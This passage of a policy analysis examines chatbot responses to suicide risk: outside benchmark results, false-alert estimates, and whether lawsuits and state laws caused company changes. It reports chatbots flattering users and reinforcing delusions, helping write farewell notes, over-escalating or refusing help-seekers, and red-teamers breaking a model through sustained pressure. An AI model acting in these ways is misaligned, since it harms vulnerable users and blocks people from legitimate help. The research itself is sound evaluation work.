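The FTC has already enforced a promise in this field. BetterHelp, an online therapy company, told users it would keep their health information private and then shared it with advertisers. In 2023 it agreed to pay $7.8 million and accept limits on sharing data. The case was relatively easy because the promise was specific and the company's conduct plainly contradicted it. A vaguer promise, such as one to respond to distress "with care", would be much harder to enforce.

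The order that settles an FTC deception case often matters more than the money. The Supreme Court limited the FTC's power to recover money for consumers in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), but a company that settles usually accepts a 20-year order, and each violation can bring a penalty of more than $50,000. If OpenAI settled a deception case on those terms, a promise about human review could become a binding duty.

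Consumer law doesn't stop a company from changing a policy it adopted voluntarily. OpenAI could delete the rope example without deceiving anyone, as long as it also stopped claiming to follow it.

A promise to a government may be no firmer. In September 2026 AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. None of the steps with deadlines is specific to mental health. The auditors could examine how companies test their chatbots' responses to a crisis if the standards required it, but Character.AI is not among the six.

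## What tests of crisis responses have found

The companies' own test results aren't comparable, so comparing products requires tests by outside researchers. Those tests show that chatbots now respond fairly well when a user plainly says they want to die, but much worse when the warning signs emerge gradually or the user declines a hotline referral. There is very little evidence on whether any of these responses prevents deaths.

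### How outsiders test a chatbot

In the simplest test, researchers send a chatbot one message and rate the reply. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so researchers repeat each question, often 100 times. These tests are cheap and easy to run on new models, but they assess only the chatbot's first reply.

To test longer exchanges, researchers often have one AI model play the user and another grade the conversation. In *VERA-MH*, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) describe an open-source test of this kind, which they developed mostly at Spring Health, a company that sells mental health care. It uses 100 invented users with different levels of suicide risk, who each have two conversations of up to 30 turns with the chatbot. The grading model answers up to 35 questions about each conversation, such as whether the chatbot asked about the risk and guided the user to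 human help. Testing one chatbot costs about $220, which even a small app maker could afford.

Simulated users may not behave like real ones. In early versions of VERA-MH, they wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. The test also grades only the model's text, so a crisis banner or an alert to a human reviewer doesn't affect the score.

Some testers pose as teenagers in the ordinary app, which lets them see the banners and alerts too but limits them to far fewer conversations. Others start from real transcripts. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) created DelusionEval, which gives a model part of a conversation from someone who reported harm and examines what the model writes next. Such transcripts can show how a failure develops but not how common it is, because people who report harm are not typical users.

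The main gap in testing is long conversations. Thirty turns is a lot for a test, but real conversations can run to thousands of turns over several weeks, according to Peart, Hafner and Rocher's *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026). Few tests come close to an adult talking to a companion chatbot every night for two months.

Testers also have to define a good reply. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, clinicians used VERA-MH's questions to rate the same conversations. Their agreement score was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The AI grader agreed with the clinicians about as closely as they agreed with each other. VERA-MH's narrow questions probably made agreement easier. Peart and colleagues describe another study in which three psychiatrists agreed poorly about 360 replies because they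 gave different priority to safety, engagement and cultural context. Clinicians can apply a rubric consistently even if it doesn't describe the best reply.

### The first tests, in 2025

In August 2025, Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, published a test that others have since repeated. Thirteen clinicians rated 30 questions about suicide by how risky it would be to answer each one directly. The team then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times.

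The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* reports that all three chatbots tested declined to answer the very-high-risk questions, and that ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk ones. The chatbots were less consistent on questions between these extremes. 404 Media reported that ChatGPT directly answered 78% of the high-risk questions, while the chatbots hesitated to answer questions from people seeking help. The researchers did not test back-and-forth conversations, a limitation that Fortune (2025) noted.

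*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) compared models with human therapists. In one scenario, a user who has just lost a job asks about tall bridges. On average, the models responded inappropriately to at least 20% of the scenarios, compared with 7% for sixteen therapists. Some models encouraged delusions, probably because they tend to agree with users. Models also expressed stigma towards people with mental health conditions, and larger, newer models had the same problems.

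Tests with simulated teenagers found worse failures. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review, reports that when the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old struggling with self-harm, a chatbot responded with harmful content 44% of the time. In November 2025, Common Sense Media described "missed breadcrumbs", clear signs of a crisis that chatbots failed to put together. The chatbots often looked for medical explanations or pursued minor details when they should have urgently directed the teenager to professional help.

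### What improved by 2026

The best evidence of improvement comes from Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour. In August 2026 it published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 model variants, some released as early as May 2024. Transluce made its 157 simulated users more realistic by using anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people talk to the companies' chatbots.

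The recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they connected users to human support more often than older models did. The newest ones reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, while GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 did so in 69% to 82%. These figures are better evidence of a trend than the companies' own because the same simulated users talked to old and new models, whereas the companies' tests changed over time.

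The remaining failures often occurred when a user presented their situation as a practical task. Recent models still helped write fiction about suicide when details suggested the user was writing about themselves, and a few helped with farewell notes. The same reply could urge the user to seek support and also supply the material they wanted, according to Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026). Such a reply would pass a test that only checked for a hotline number.

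RAND repeated its own test in March 2026, with less encouraging results. For *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) put the same 30 questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama. They used both the companies' own apps and the application programming interface (API), which connects other companies' software to a model. The apps directly answered 4.6% of very-high-risk questions and 48.4% of high-risk ones, compared with 24.8% and 80.1% through the API.

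The second test added Grok and Llama, so these numbers don't show that chatbots got worse after 2025. A direct answer can also be harmless. If a user asks for advice about suicidal thoughts, a reply that recommends calling 988 counts as direct, while a flat refusal does not. The comparison between apps and the API is more useful because it suggests that some of the safety people see in ChatGPT comes from the controls around the model.

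Transluce, however, found that apart from crisis banners, models were not generally safer in the consumer apps than through the API. Both results could be right, because a filter can catch one explicit question about suicide but may make little difference in a longer conversation where no single message is alarming.

### Signs that emerge gradually

Peart and colleagues tested this problem with a simulated user who asks for everyday help, such as a recipe or a reply to a friend, and mentions five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse along the way. The five signs either all appear in the last of 21 messages or are spread across the conversation. For each case, two mental health support workers set the minimum response, which ranged from gently suggesting support to putting the user's safety before the task.

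| Model | Met the standard, signs in one message | Met the standard, signs spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The support workers expected almost the same response in both versions, so the gap is hard to justify. But the standard was demanding and came from two people at one London service. GPT-5.5 met it in only 3% of the spread-out conversations, but suggested support in 71%. The researchers also used the API with reasoning switched off. ChatGPT itself might do better, because it can send sensitive conversations to a reasoning model.

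In clinicians' role plays for the company mPathic, models also handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026).

A model may recognise a crisis and still not do enough about it. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, in which clinicians wrote the users' messages. The median model met 71.4% of the clinicians' criteria, weighted by importance, and the best met 88.4%. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it left out at least one step the clinicians wanted, such as naming a particular crisis service. In most of these conversations the model still offered some route to human help, but in 5.5% it offered none.

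Most of the multi-turn conversations in DistressBench contain only three messages from the user, and models still scored lower on them than on single messages. The team also collected 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which people tried to make one model fail. They succeeded in 18, most often by getting it to flatter or agree with the user. This shows that the model's safeguards could fail under sustained pressure, but not how often ordinary long conversations go wrong.

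### When the user turns down the hotline

Many people won't call a hotline the first time a chatbot suggests it. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested how 17 chatbots respond to such refusals in 2,550 scripted conversations. The user disclosed suicidal thoughts, refused up to ten suggestions of outside help and then changed the subject to medieval history.

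Every chatbot recommended outside help, nearly always in its first reply. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always dropped the recommendation when the user first refused, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually repeated it through all ten refusals. For all five chatbots tested in two consecutive versions, the newer version stopped recommending help sooner. The user's level of danger made little difference. On average, chatbots persisted through only 1.26 more refusals when the user intended to act than when the user passively wished to be dead.

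Chatbots that repeatedly recommended outside help did not always keep checking on the user's safety. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help but, once the subject changed, asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies. After a user refused outside help, the Claude models rarely mentioned it again but asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply. Chatbots that dropped the referral sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's support. This could comfort someone who has nobody else, but it could also make them less likely to seek support from other people.

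Of the 8,818 replies in the study that urged a user to seek outside help after a refusal, only 2% asked what was stopping the user. If the adult in the test answers the chatbot's suggestion with "I've called them before and it didn't help," a good counsellor would ask what went wrong.

The best-performing chatbot also varies from test to test. Claude Opus 5 did best with scattered signs of a crisis, but the Claude models were among the quickest to stop recommending help. Muse Spark 1.2, from a different company, came first in DistressBench. A company could truthfully advertise only the test on which its chatbot did well.

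### Companions and wellness apps

Companion chatbots did far worse than general-purpose ones in a test with simulated teenagers. According to HealthDay, general-purpose chatbots responded appropriately 83.3% of the time, compared with 22.2% for companion chatbots. General-purpose chatbots referred the teenager to a specific resource in 73.3% of cases, and companion chatbots did so in 11.1%.

The gap may have narrowed since then, because state laws now require many companion apps to make referrals. The big 2026 benchmarks mostly test models from large developers rather than companion apps, so they can't show whether the gap has narrowed. Researchers therefore know least about current versions of the products that gave the worst responses.

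Apps built for mental health may be no safer than general chatbots. Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026) describes a test of 29 chatbots, 24 of them intended for mental health care. None responded adequately to a user who became increasingly suicidal, according to the review that summarised RAND's first test. A wellness app that uses a model through an API may also lack the controls that made the companies' own apps more cautious in RAND's second test.

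Newer products may do better. Spring Health reports that its AI scored 82 out of 100 on the VERA-MH test, higher than general-purpose chatbots. But the company helped write the test and changed its product after an earlier score, so an independent result would be more convincing.

*Beyond Simulations* used real conversations to test Ash, the therapy chatbot from Slingshot AI. An AI judge screened 20,000 conversations, and clinicians reviewed the ones it flagged. They found no suicidal users who had gone without crisis resources, but they did find three mentions of self-harm that had not triggered a crisis response. These results are encouraging, but the clinicians could not catch cases the judge missed, and Slingshot's staff took part in the study.

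### How often chatbots overreact

Researchers have measured missed crises much more carefully than false alarms. Ten of VERA-MH's 100 invented users have no suicidal thoughts, but the grader stops when it finds no risk in a conversation, so a chatbot could recommend a hotline to all ten and lose no points. DistressBench contains only conversations about suicide and self-harm, so it can't measure false alarms in ordinary conversations.

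Some evidence suggests that chatbots overreact. When researchers gave chatbots descriptions of suicidal veterans, GPT-4o recommended hospital for every one, regardless of urgency, according to the same review. The chatbots rated the least urgent cases as more dangerous than clinicians did, and the most urgent as less dangerous. Making such a chatbot more cautious in all cases would correct its underestimates of the most urgent ones but worsen its overestimates of the least urgent.

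A chatbot can also overreact without mentioning a hotline. *MHSafeEval* (2026) includes "overpathologizing", or treating normal emotions as symptoms, among the harms it measures. In a severe example, the chatbot recommends a full psychiatric evaluation on very little evidence.

Refusals are the easiest kind of overreaction to count. Anthropic's refusal rate of 0.075% for harmless requests is reassuring, but it covers only one model and doesn't count unnecessary hotline messages. In RAND's 2026 test, at least one chatbot refused a user who asked for advice about suicidal thoughts, saying it could not help with requests related to self-harm.

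Automated grading could make these problems worse. *aipsy-judge* (2026) compared three AI models as judges of the same 3,000 items. Claude flagged a crisis in 16.2% of them, Gemini in 12.0% and GPT-5 in 10.7%, and the judges flagged more crises than a psychologist did. That is acceptable if a person checks each flag, but a chatbot trained to score well with such a judge might learn to flag crises where there are none.

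No published study appears to report how often people who are sad but not suicidal get a hotline message from the apps they actually use, though that figure would matter most here.

### How many alerts would be false

Published accuracy rates can be used to estimate how many false alerts a crisis classifier produces. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested a filter from Verily, the health company where most of them work. They ran it and OpenAI's general moderation filter on 1,800 simulated messages and on 794 messages from an outside dataset about suicide and self-harm.

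Suppose a chatbot has a million weekly users and 0.15% of them, or 1,500 people, are in a suicidal crisis, the share OpenAI reported for ChatGPT. For simplicity, suppose also that the filter judges each user once a week. The number of crises it finds is 1,500 times the share of crises it catches. The number of false alerts is 998,500 times the share of the other users it wrongly flags.

| Filter and test messages | Crises caught | Safe messages wrongly flagged | People found | People missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are false |
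|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily, simulated | 99.0% | 0.8% | 1,485 | 15 | about 8,000 | 84% |
| Verily, outside dataset | 98.2% | 14.1% | 1,473 | 27 | about 141,000 | 99% |
| OpenAI, simulated | 41.9% | 0.1% | 629 | 871 | about 1,000 | 61% |
| OpenAI, outside dataset | 88.2% | 10.1% | 1,323 | 177 | about 101,000 | 99% |

Most alerts are false in every row, even though Verily's filter is about 99% accurate on its own simulated messages. The safe messages in that set were easy to classify, with subjects such as appointments and insurance. The safe messages in the outside dataset were closer to the subject of suicide, and both filters wrongly flagged far more of them. Most chatbot users are asking about work or homework, so the true number of false alerts probably lies between the two results. Those alerts would disproportionately involve people who are unhappy but not in danger.

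Judging each user only once understates how many people a filter would falsely flag. If someone sends 50 messages a week and each has an independent 0.8% chance of a false flag, there is about a 33% chance that at least one will be flagged. Real errors would not be independent, because one person's messages resemble each other, but a company should still judge whole conversations rather than act on every flagged message. Nelson and colleagues conclude that people should check the alerts, which is practical for a clinic but very expensive for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

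### Whether hotline messages help

A hotline message can help only if someone acts on it or finds comfort in it. According to research that Nepal and colleagues cite, only a minority of people who see a crisis line's details while searching online about suicide call the line. The people with the most severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help. Programmes that encourage people to seek help have improved their attitudes towards it but have not, on average, made them more likely to seek it.

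Some people have reasons not to call the 988 crisis line. A participant in *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) felt that 988 had invaded their privacy by checking their location. Mental health professionals in the same study generally supported referring people to human care because they thought a chatbot's output was too unpredictable in a crisis.

*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) is a study of people who had used chatbots during a crisis. One respondent complained that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and went to sleep instead of calling. Of all respondents, 16% went to sleep after talking to a chatbot. The study treats this as a sign that the immediate danger had eased, which is plausible, but nobody knows what those people would have done without the chatbot.

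A crisis referral might persuade more people to seek help if it also asks what could stop them. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) ran a randomised trial on Koko, a peer-support app, with users whose posts suggested a crisis. One group received the usual referral. The other also received a short automated exchange about what might stop them from using it, and reported using crisis services 23% more often. Fewer than half of the participants answered the follow-up questions, so the true effect could be smaller. Still, the trial is good evidence for asking about barriers, which the chatbots in Nepal's study almost never did.

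Evidence on what happens to users afterwards is much weaker. In a survey by the charity Mental Health UK, cited by Peart and colleagues, 20% of people who used chatbots for their mental health said this had helped them avoid a potential crisis, while 9% said a chatbot had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* reports that 14.7% of 3,466 US adolescents surveyed said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. These answers are good reason for concern, but people can misjudge what caused or prevented a crisis, and neither survey can show what would have happened without the chatbot.

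No published trial appears to have randomly assigned suicidal users to different chatbot responses and then counted suicide attempts. The Therabot trial excluded actively suicidal people. If, hypothetically, 5% of users attempted suicide within six months after the usual response and 4% did so after a better one, a trial would need about 6,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few universities could recruit that many suicidal chatbot users and follow them for six months. OpenAI estimates that it has far more such users every week, and it could ask for their consent to compare two responses that clinicians already consider acceptable.

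## Which rule changed which behaviour

Chatbots respond better to plainly suicidal messages than they did in 2024. Legislatures, courts, regulators and the companies were all trying to change these responses during that time, so it is hard to tell which of them caused the improvement, and therefore which rule another state should copy.

### What counts as an effect

A rule counts as having changed how a chatbot responds to a crisis if the response changed, it would not have changed in the same way or at the same time without the rule, and the change reached users. A company that publishes a protocol but doesn't change its chatbot fails the first condition. A feature released on the date already planned fails the second, and an alert that hardly any parents switch on largely fails the third.

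A rule or lawsuit can also have an effect by making a change happen sooner. If a lawsuit made OpenAI release a safer model four weeks early, that model would respond to about 1.2 million users showing suicidal intent in each of those weeks.

Nobody can observe what a company would have done without a rule, so the evidence is indirect. Timing is the easiest evidence to collect, but a change that follows a lawsuit may have been in preparation for months. Comparing states works only if companies treat users differently from state to state, and most prefer a single national product. Comparing companies that a rule affects more with those it affects less can fail too, because a company may improve its chatbot after seeing a rival sued.

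Stated reasons and internal documents are the most direct evidence of motive, but companies write public statements with legal risk in mind. In California, plaintiffs in strict liability cases can use later safety improvements as evidence, which gives a company a reason to describe each improvement as long planned. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) covered both new safety features and the lawsuits, and promised to keep improving the technology "independent of any litigation". That may be true, but OpenAI would have written much the same if the lawsuits were driving the improvements.

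### Ten changes and the events before them

The table lists ten changes, with the main legal events of the 90 days before each. The reasons are the companies' own.

| Change | Layer | Legal events in the previous 90 days | Stated reason | Users reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withdraws a flattering GPT-4o, April 2025 | Model | Utah's chatbot law | Replies too flattering | Users of the default model |
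| OpenAI adds break reminders, 4 August 2025 | Interface | *Garcia* ruling; Illinois ban | Helping users control their time | Users in long sessions |
| Ash blocks Illinois, by September 2025 | Access | Illinois ban | State policy on such services | Illinois users of one app |
| OpenAI adds parental controls and alerts, 29 September 2025 | Alerts and settings | *Raine*; FTC inquiry | Families need support | Teenagers with linked accounts |
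| OpenAI retrains GPT-5, 3 October 2025 | Training | *Raine*; FTC inquiry | Recognising distress better | Users of the default model |
| Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s, 25 November 2025 | Access | FTC inquiry; SB 243 signed | News reports and regulators' questions | Under-18s |
| Meta withdraws AI characters from teenagers, January 2026 | Access | SB 243 takes effect | New version in preparation | Teenagers |
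| Google redesigns Gemini's help panel, April 2026 | Interface | *Gavalas* suit | Quicker connection to help | Users whose chats suggest a crisis |
| OpenAI adds Trusted Contact, 7 May 2026 | Human escalation | Greenwich ruling | Connecting users with people they trust | Adults who nominate someone |
| OpenAI announces safety summaries, 14 May 2026 | Context and training | Greenwich ruling | Risk can emerge over time | Users with serious warning signs |

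A legal event preceded every change, but this is little evidence that the law caused any of them. Since May 2025, courts, legislatures and regulators have acted so often that a change made on any day would also have followed a legal event within 90 days.

Timing alone is weak evidence of what prompted a change, as Google's panel shows. The family of Jonathan Gavalas, who died by suicide, had sued Google the month before it announced the panel, but the announcement did not mention the case, according to Engadget's *Google updates Gemini's mental health safeguards*. Google had responded to the suit by saying that Gemini referred him to a crisis hotline many times and promising to keep improving its safeguards. A panel that stays on the screen goes further than repeating a phone number. But Google's *An update on our mental health work* says the design was developed with clinical experts, which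 probably took more than a month.

The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) inferred from the timing that lawyers were behind Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chat for under-18s. The *Garcia* lawsuit was already a year old by then, though other families had sued since. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the company cited questions from regulators. This is better evidence of outside pressure, because companies have little to gain by admitting to it. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said the company would eventually have made the change anyway (The Star's *Character.AI to ban children under 18 from talking to its chatbots* (2025)). Both statements can be true if outside pressure affected only when the company made the change.

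The change with the clearest cause came from user complaints, not law. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe it in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Before the April 2025 update, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that the new version validated users too readily. OpenAI released it anyway because people in trials preferred it and were more likely to return each day. Within two days, user complaints had persuaded the company to withdraw it. The complaints fixed only part of the problem, because OpenAI went back to a March version that Altman also considered too flattering.

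### OpenAI in August 2025

The Raines' lawsuit against OpenAI is the one most likely to have changed a general-purpose chatbot. On 26 August 2025, the day they sued, OpenAI published a post admitting weaknesses in its safeguards. It introduced parental controls and a retrained model within six weeks.

OpenAI wrote that it had intended to share more after its next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" had made it important to do so sooner. OpenAI came close to admitting that outside events brought the post forward, but didn't say whether the lawsuit or the publicity was responsible. Benj Edwards (2025), in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*, noted that the post came after the New York Times had reported on the suit. Lawsuits generate press coverage, so it may be pointless to credit one and not the other.

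Much of the work had started before the suit. In June, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, gave staff a presentation on making ChatGPT safe for vulnerable users. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published 22 days before the suit, introduced break reminders. It also acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise delusion or emotional dependency, and said the company was developing tools to detect distress. GPT-5 came out three days after that post. OpenAI reported that it gave at least 25% fewer poor replies in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o.

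After the suit, OpenAI faced new pressure almost every week. On 5 September the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were reviewing its plan to restructure as a for-profit company, wrote to OpenAI about deaths linked to ChatGPT. The FTC opened its inquiry on 11 September, and Matthew Raine testified at a Senate hearing on 16 September. California's legislature passed SB 243 that month, and the governor signed it on 13 October. The two attorneys general may have had the most influence, because they could have obstructed the restructuring, which OpenAI badly wanted.

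Some of the changes match the suit more closely than others. The Raines had not known what their son was telling ChatGPT, and alerts to parents address that problem. SB 243 does not require such alerts. OpenAI said it had begun building tools for families earlier in the year, but it set a date for parental controls only after the suit.

The retrained model fits the suit less well. OpenAI published scores for the August and October versions on several tests, including some on subjects the Raines never raised:

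| Test subject | August version | October version | Fall in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm intent | 87.4% | 93.3% | 47% |
| Threatening harassment | 65.3% | 70.6% | 15% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 78.2% | 83.4% | 24% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27.3% | 92.6% | 90% |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% | 95% |

The score for self-harm intent, the subject closest to *Raine*, rose by about six points, not much more than the scores for harassment and violence. It had less room to improve, and the number of failures did fall by almost half. But by far the largest gains were on delusions and emotional reliance, the weaknesses OpenAI had identified before the Raines sued. (Their complaint also describes emotional dependence, so the separation isn't perfect.)

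The suit and the publicity around it probably led OpenAI to make its admission and introduce the parental alerts weeks, or perhaps months, earlier. The suit and publicity probably did not start the retraining, although they may have sped it up. Dated project plans and staff messages would be much stronger evidence, and plaintiffs in the California cases may be able to obtain them.

The legal pressure on OpenAI also conflicted with commercial pressure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

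### Does a chatbot answer differently in Illinois?

The state therapy bans should allow a simple experiment. Testers could send the adult's 1 a.m. message to the same chatbot from Illinois and from Indiana, which has no such ban, and compare the replies. If the chatbot responded well 90% of the time in one state and 85% in the other, about 690 messages from each state would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The test would cost little, but nobody appears to have published one.

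A comparison of chatbot replies in states with and without bans would probably find no difference, since the bans mostly don't cover general-purpose chatbots. But the same result could also mean that a company had changed its replies in every state to satisfy the strictest one. Researchers would need tests from before and after the law to rule that out.

The Illinois ban almost certainly led Ash, an app sold as therapy, to block users in the state, but it did not improve any reply to a suicidal user. According to the think tank AEI, Ash's makers told Illinois users that they had "decided not to operate in Illinois" while the state worked out its policy. Ash stayed available elsewhere.

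Earkick kept operating in Illinois but changed how it described itself. Shastri (2025), in *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda*, reports that Earkick users can set up a "panic button" to call someone they trust. The company's chief executive said that nobody would call the police if a user mentioned self-harm, and that Earkick was never designed to prevent suicide. There is no sign that the Illinois law changed what Earkick does in a crisis.

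The best test of how chatbots respond to a licensing rule comes from legal advice. Every state lets anyone explain the law in general but allows only licensed lawyers to apply it to a person's situation. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) turned 65 court rulings on unlicensed practice into test conversations and ran them on 23 models released since 2023. In 58.4% of replies, the models gave the kind of advice the courts had reserved for lawyers. Newer models gave such advice more often, although the rule had hardly changed.

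The researchers also ran each conversation both with and without naming the user's state. Naming the state made 21 of the 23 models more likely to give legal advice, by a median of 4.4 percentage points, probably because a model can be more specific when the conversation identifies which state's law applies. Naming the state did not make the models more careful about that state's licensing rule.

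This is discouraging for the therapy bans, but it shows the weakness of a rule that states have barely enforced against chatbots. In the pending case *Nippon Life Insurance Co. v. OpenAI*, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a tool and so cannot practise law. The Illinois ban explicitly mentions AI and carries a set fine, so that argument would be harder to make against it.

The evidence is clearer for California's SB 243, which very probably caused Anthropic to publish its "Protocol for Addressing Expressions of Suicidal Ideation, Suicide, and Self-Harm Risk". The title closely follows the statute's wording, and the document also uses the statute's phrase "evidence-based methods". But the protocol points readers to safeguards that Anthropic had described in December 2025, before the law took effect, so it is not evidence that the law changed how Claude replies.

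### Did companies that nobody had sued change less?

If lawsuits were the main cause of improvement, companies that faced them should have improved more. No family is known to have sued Anthropic over a suicide in 2025, but the share of poor responses on its multi-turn tests fell by about two-thirds between Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, and Opus 4.5 in November. At OpenAI, which was sued, failures on its hard suicide tests fell by about three-fifths between August and October.

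Anthropic, which faced no similar lawsuit, improved about as much as OpenAI. The comparison is rough because their tests differ, and Anthropic compared two separate models while OpenAI compared versions of one. Transluce also found large improvements in newer models from several developers.

This suggests that a company can improve without being sued, though lawsuits may still have had an effect, since Anthropic could see what was happening to OpenAI. Being sued also doesn't guarantee improvement. By 2026 OpenAI faced dozens of suits, yet GPT-5.5 did far worse than Claude Opus 5 when Peart and colleagues scattered signs of a crisis through a conversation.

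Outside testers have also found Claude's crisis responses fairly strong. Common Sense Media (2026) reported that Claude offered crisis resources to testers posing as teenagers and held firm when they pushed back or changed the subject. Nepal and colleagues' results for Claude were more mixed.

Companion apps would make a better comparison, because the state laws were written for them and only some of their makers have been sued. But *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) found no earlier reproducible framework for comparing deployed companion platforms under identical conditions. Without scores from before the laws, researchers can't measure what the laws changed.

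A company's own policy may have the strongest measured association with behaviour. Anthropic's 2023 constitution, the principles it uses in training, included an instruction to avoid seeming to give specific legal advice. The company dropped that instruction in January 2026. Escher and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, gave legal advice 35.6 percentage points more often than Claude Haiku 4.5, released before the revision. Fable gave it more often in 60 of the 65 cases. Fable is a much more capable model, which may account for some of the gap, but the increase followed the company's decision while the licensing rule stayed the same.

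### What other fields suggest

No published study appears to have measured whether liability, licensing or payment rules deter chatbot makers. Research on medicine and the internet gives some idea of what to expect.

Liability changes what professionals do, but not always for the better. Active-duty members of the US armed forces cannot sue over careless treatment in military hospitals, but their families can. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used this difference to estimate that immunity from suits reduced hospital spending on patients by 5%, with no measurable harm to their health. The threat of being sued had apparently led doctors to provide care that did little good. By contrast, Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found that after five states capped malpractice damages, preventable complications in their hospitals rose compared with other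 states.

Both findings are believable, because liability can encourage careful work and useless precautions at the same time. An unnecessary hotline message protects a chatbot maker in the same way that an unnecessary scan protects a hospital. The message costs the company almost nothing, so chatbot makers may be even more inclined than hospitals to take unnecessary precautions.

New liability can also make companies withdraw a service. In March 2018 Congress passed FOSTA, which exposed websites to suits and prosecution over sex trafficking and prostitution. Within days, Craigslist closed its entire US personals section, although many of the advertisements had nothing to do with either. Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chat for teenagers resembles Craigslist's withdrawal more than an improvement in the chatbot's replies.

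The evidence for licensing is weaker. *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?* (Kleiner and Kudrle, 2000) compared the teeth of new Air Force recruits from states with strict and lenient rules for licensing dentists. Stricter rules raised prices but did not lead to healthier teeth. But no state lets untrained people practise dentistry, so the study compares only degrees of strictness and offers little evidence about a complete ban on AI therapists.

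Payment mainly changes the care that the payer measures. England began paying family doctors for meeting quality targets in 2004. *Effects of Pay for Performance on the Quality of Primary Care in England* (Campbell, Reeves and colleagues, 2009) found that asthma and diabetes care initially improved faster, but the parts of asthma and heart disease care that earned no payment got worse. Care for suicide risk could suffer in the same way under Medicare's ACCESS model, which has no separate measure of that risk.

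### The levers side by side

The ratings below are judgements based on how each lever works now. Precision means how exactly a lever specifies what a chatbot should do in a crisis.

| Lever | Reach | Precision | Speed | Enforceability | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy licensing | Low: mostly misses general-purpose chatbots | Low: concerns who offers therapy | High: Ash soon blocked Illinois | Medium: a false title is easy to prove, "therapy" is not | Serious: users may move to less suitable products |
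| Crisis-protocol laws | Medium: twelve states, and some definitions exclude ChatGPT | Medium: require a referral but rarely a good reply | Medium: SB 243 took effect 80 days after signing | Medium: a banner is easy to check, a conversation is not | Moderate: they reward over-escalation |
| Device law | Low: depends on what the maker claims | Medium: the FDA can demand crisis tests but has no standard | Low: trials and reviews take years | High: the FDA can keep a device off the market | Serious: makers may avoid useful crisis features |
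| Malpractice and duty to protect | Low: require a professional or special relationship | High for therapists: assessment, safety plan, follow-up | Low: courts decide case by case | Low for chatbots: the duty itself is disputed | Serious: mistaken police reports and less disclosure |
| Product liability and consumer protection | High: cover makers of all four products | Medium: juries see whole conversations but can't write a protocol | Low: no verdict yet | Medium: rich companies can pay, start-ups may not | Moderate: companies may refuse to discuss suicide |
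| Payment | Very low: most users never involve an insurer | Low: no payment depends on the crisis response | Medium: CMS can revise terms yearly | High: a payer can withhold money | Moderate: developers may neglect what isn't measured |
| Voluntary policy | High: applies across borders, but some companies have none | High: can cover ambiguous messages | High: OpenAI retrained a model in weeks | Low: the company can rewrite it | Moderate: commercial pressure can reverse it |

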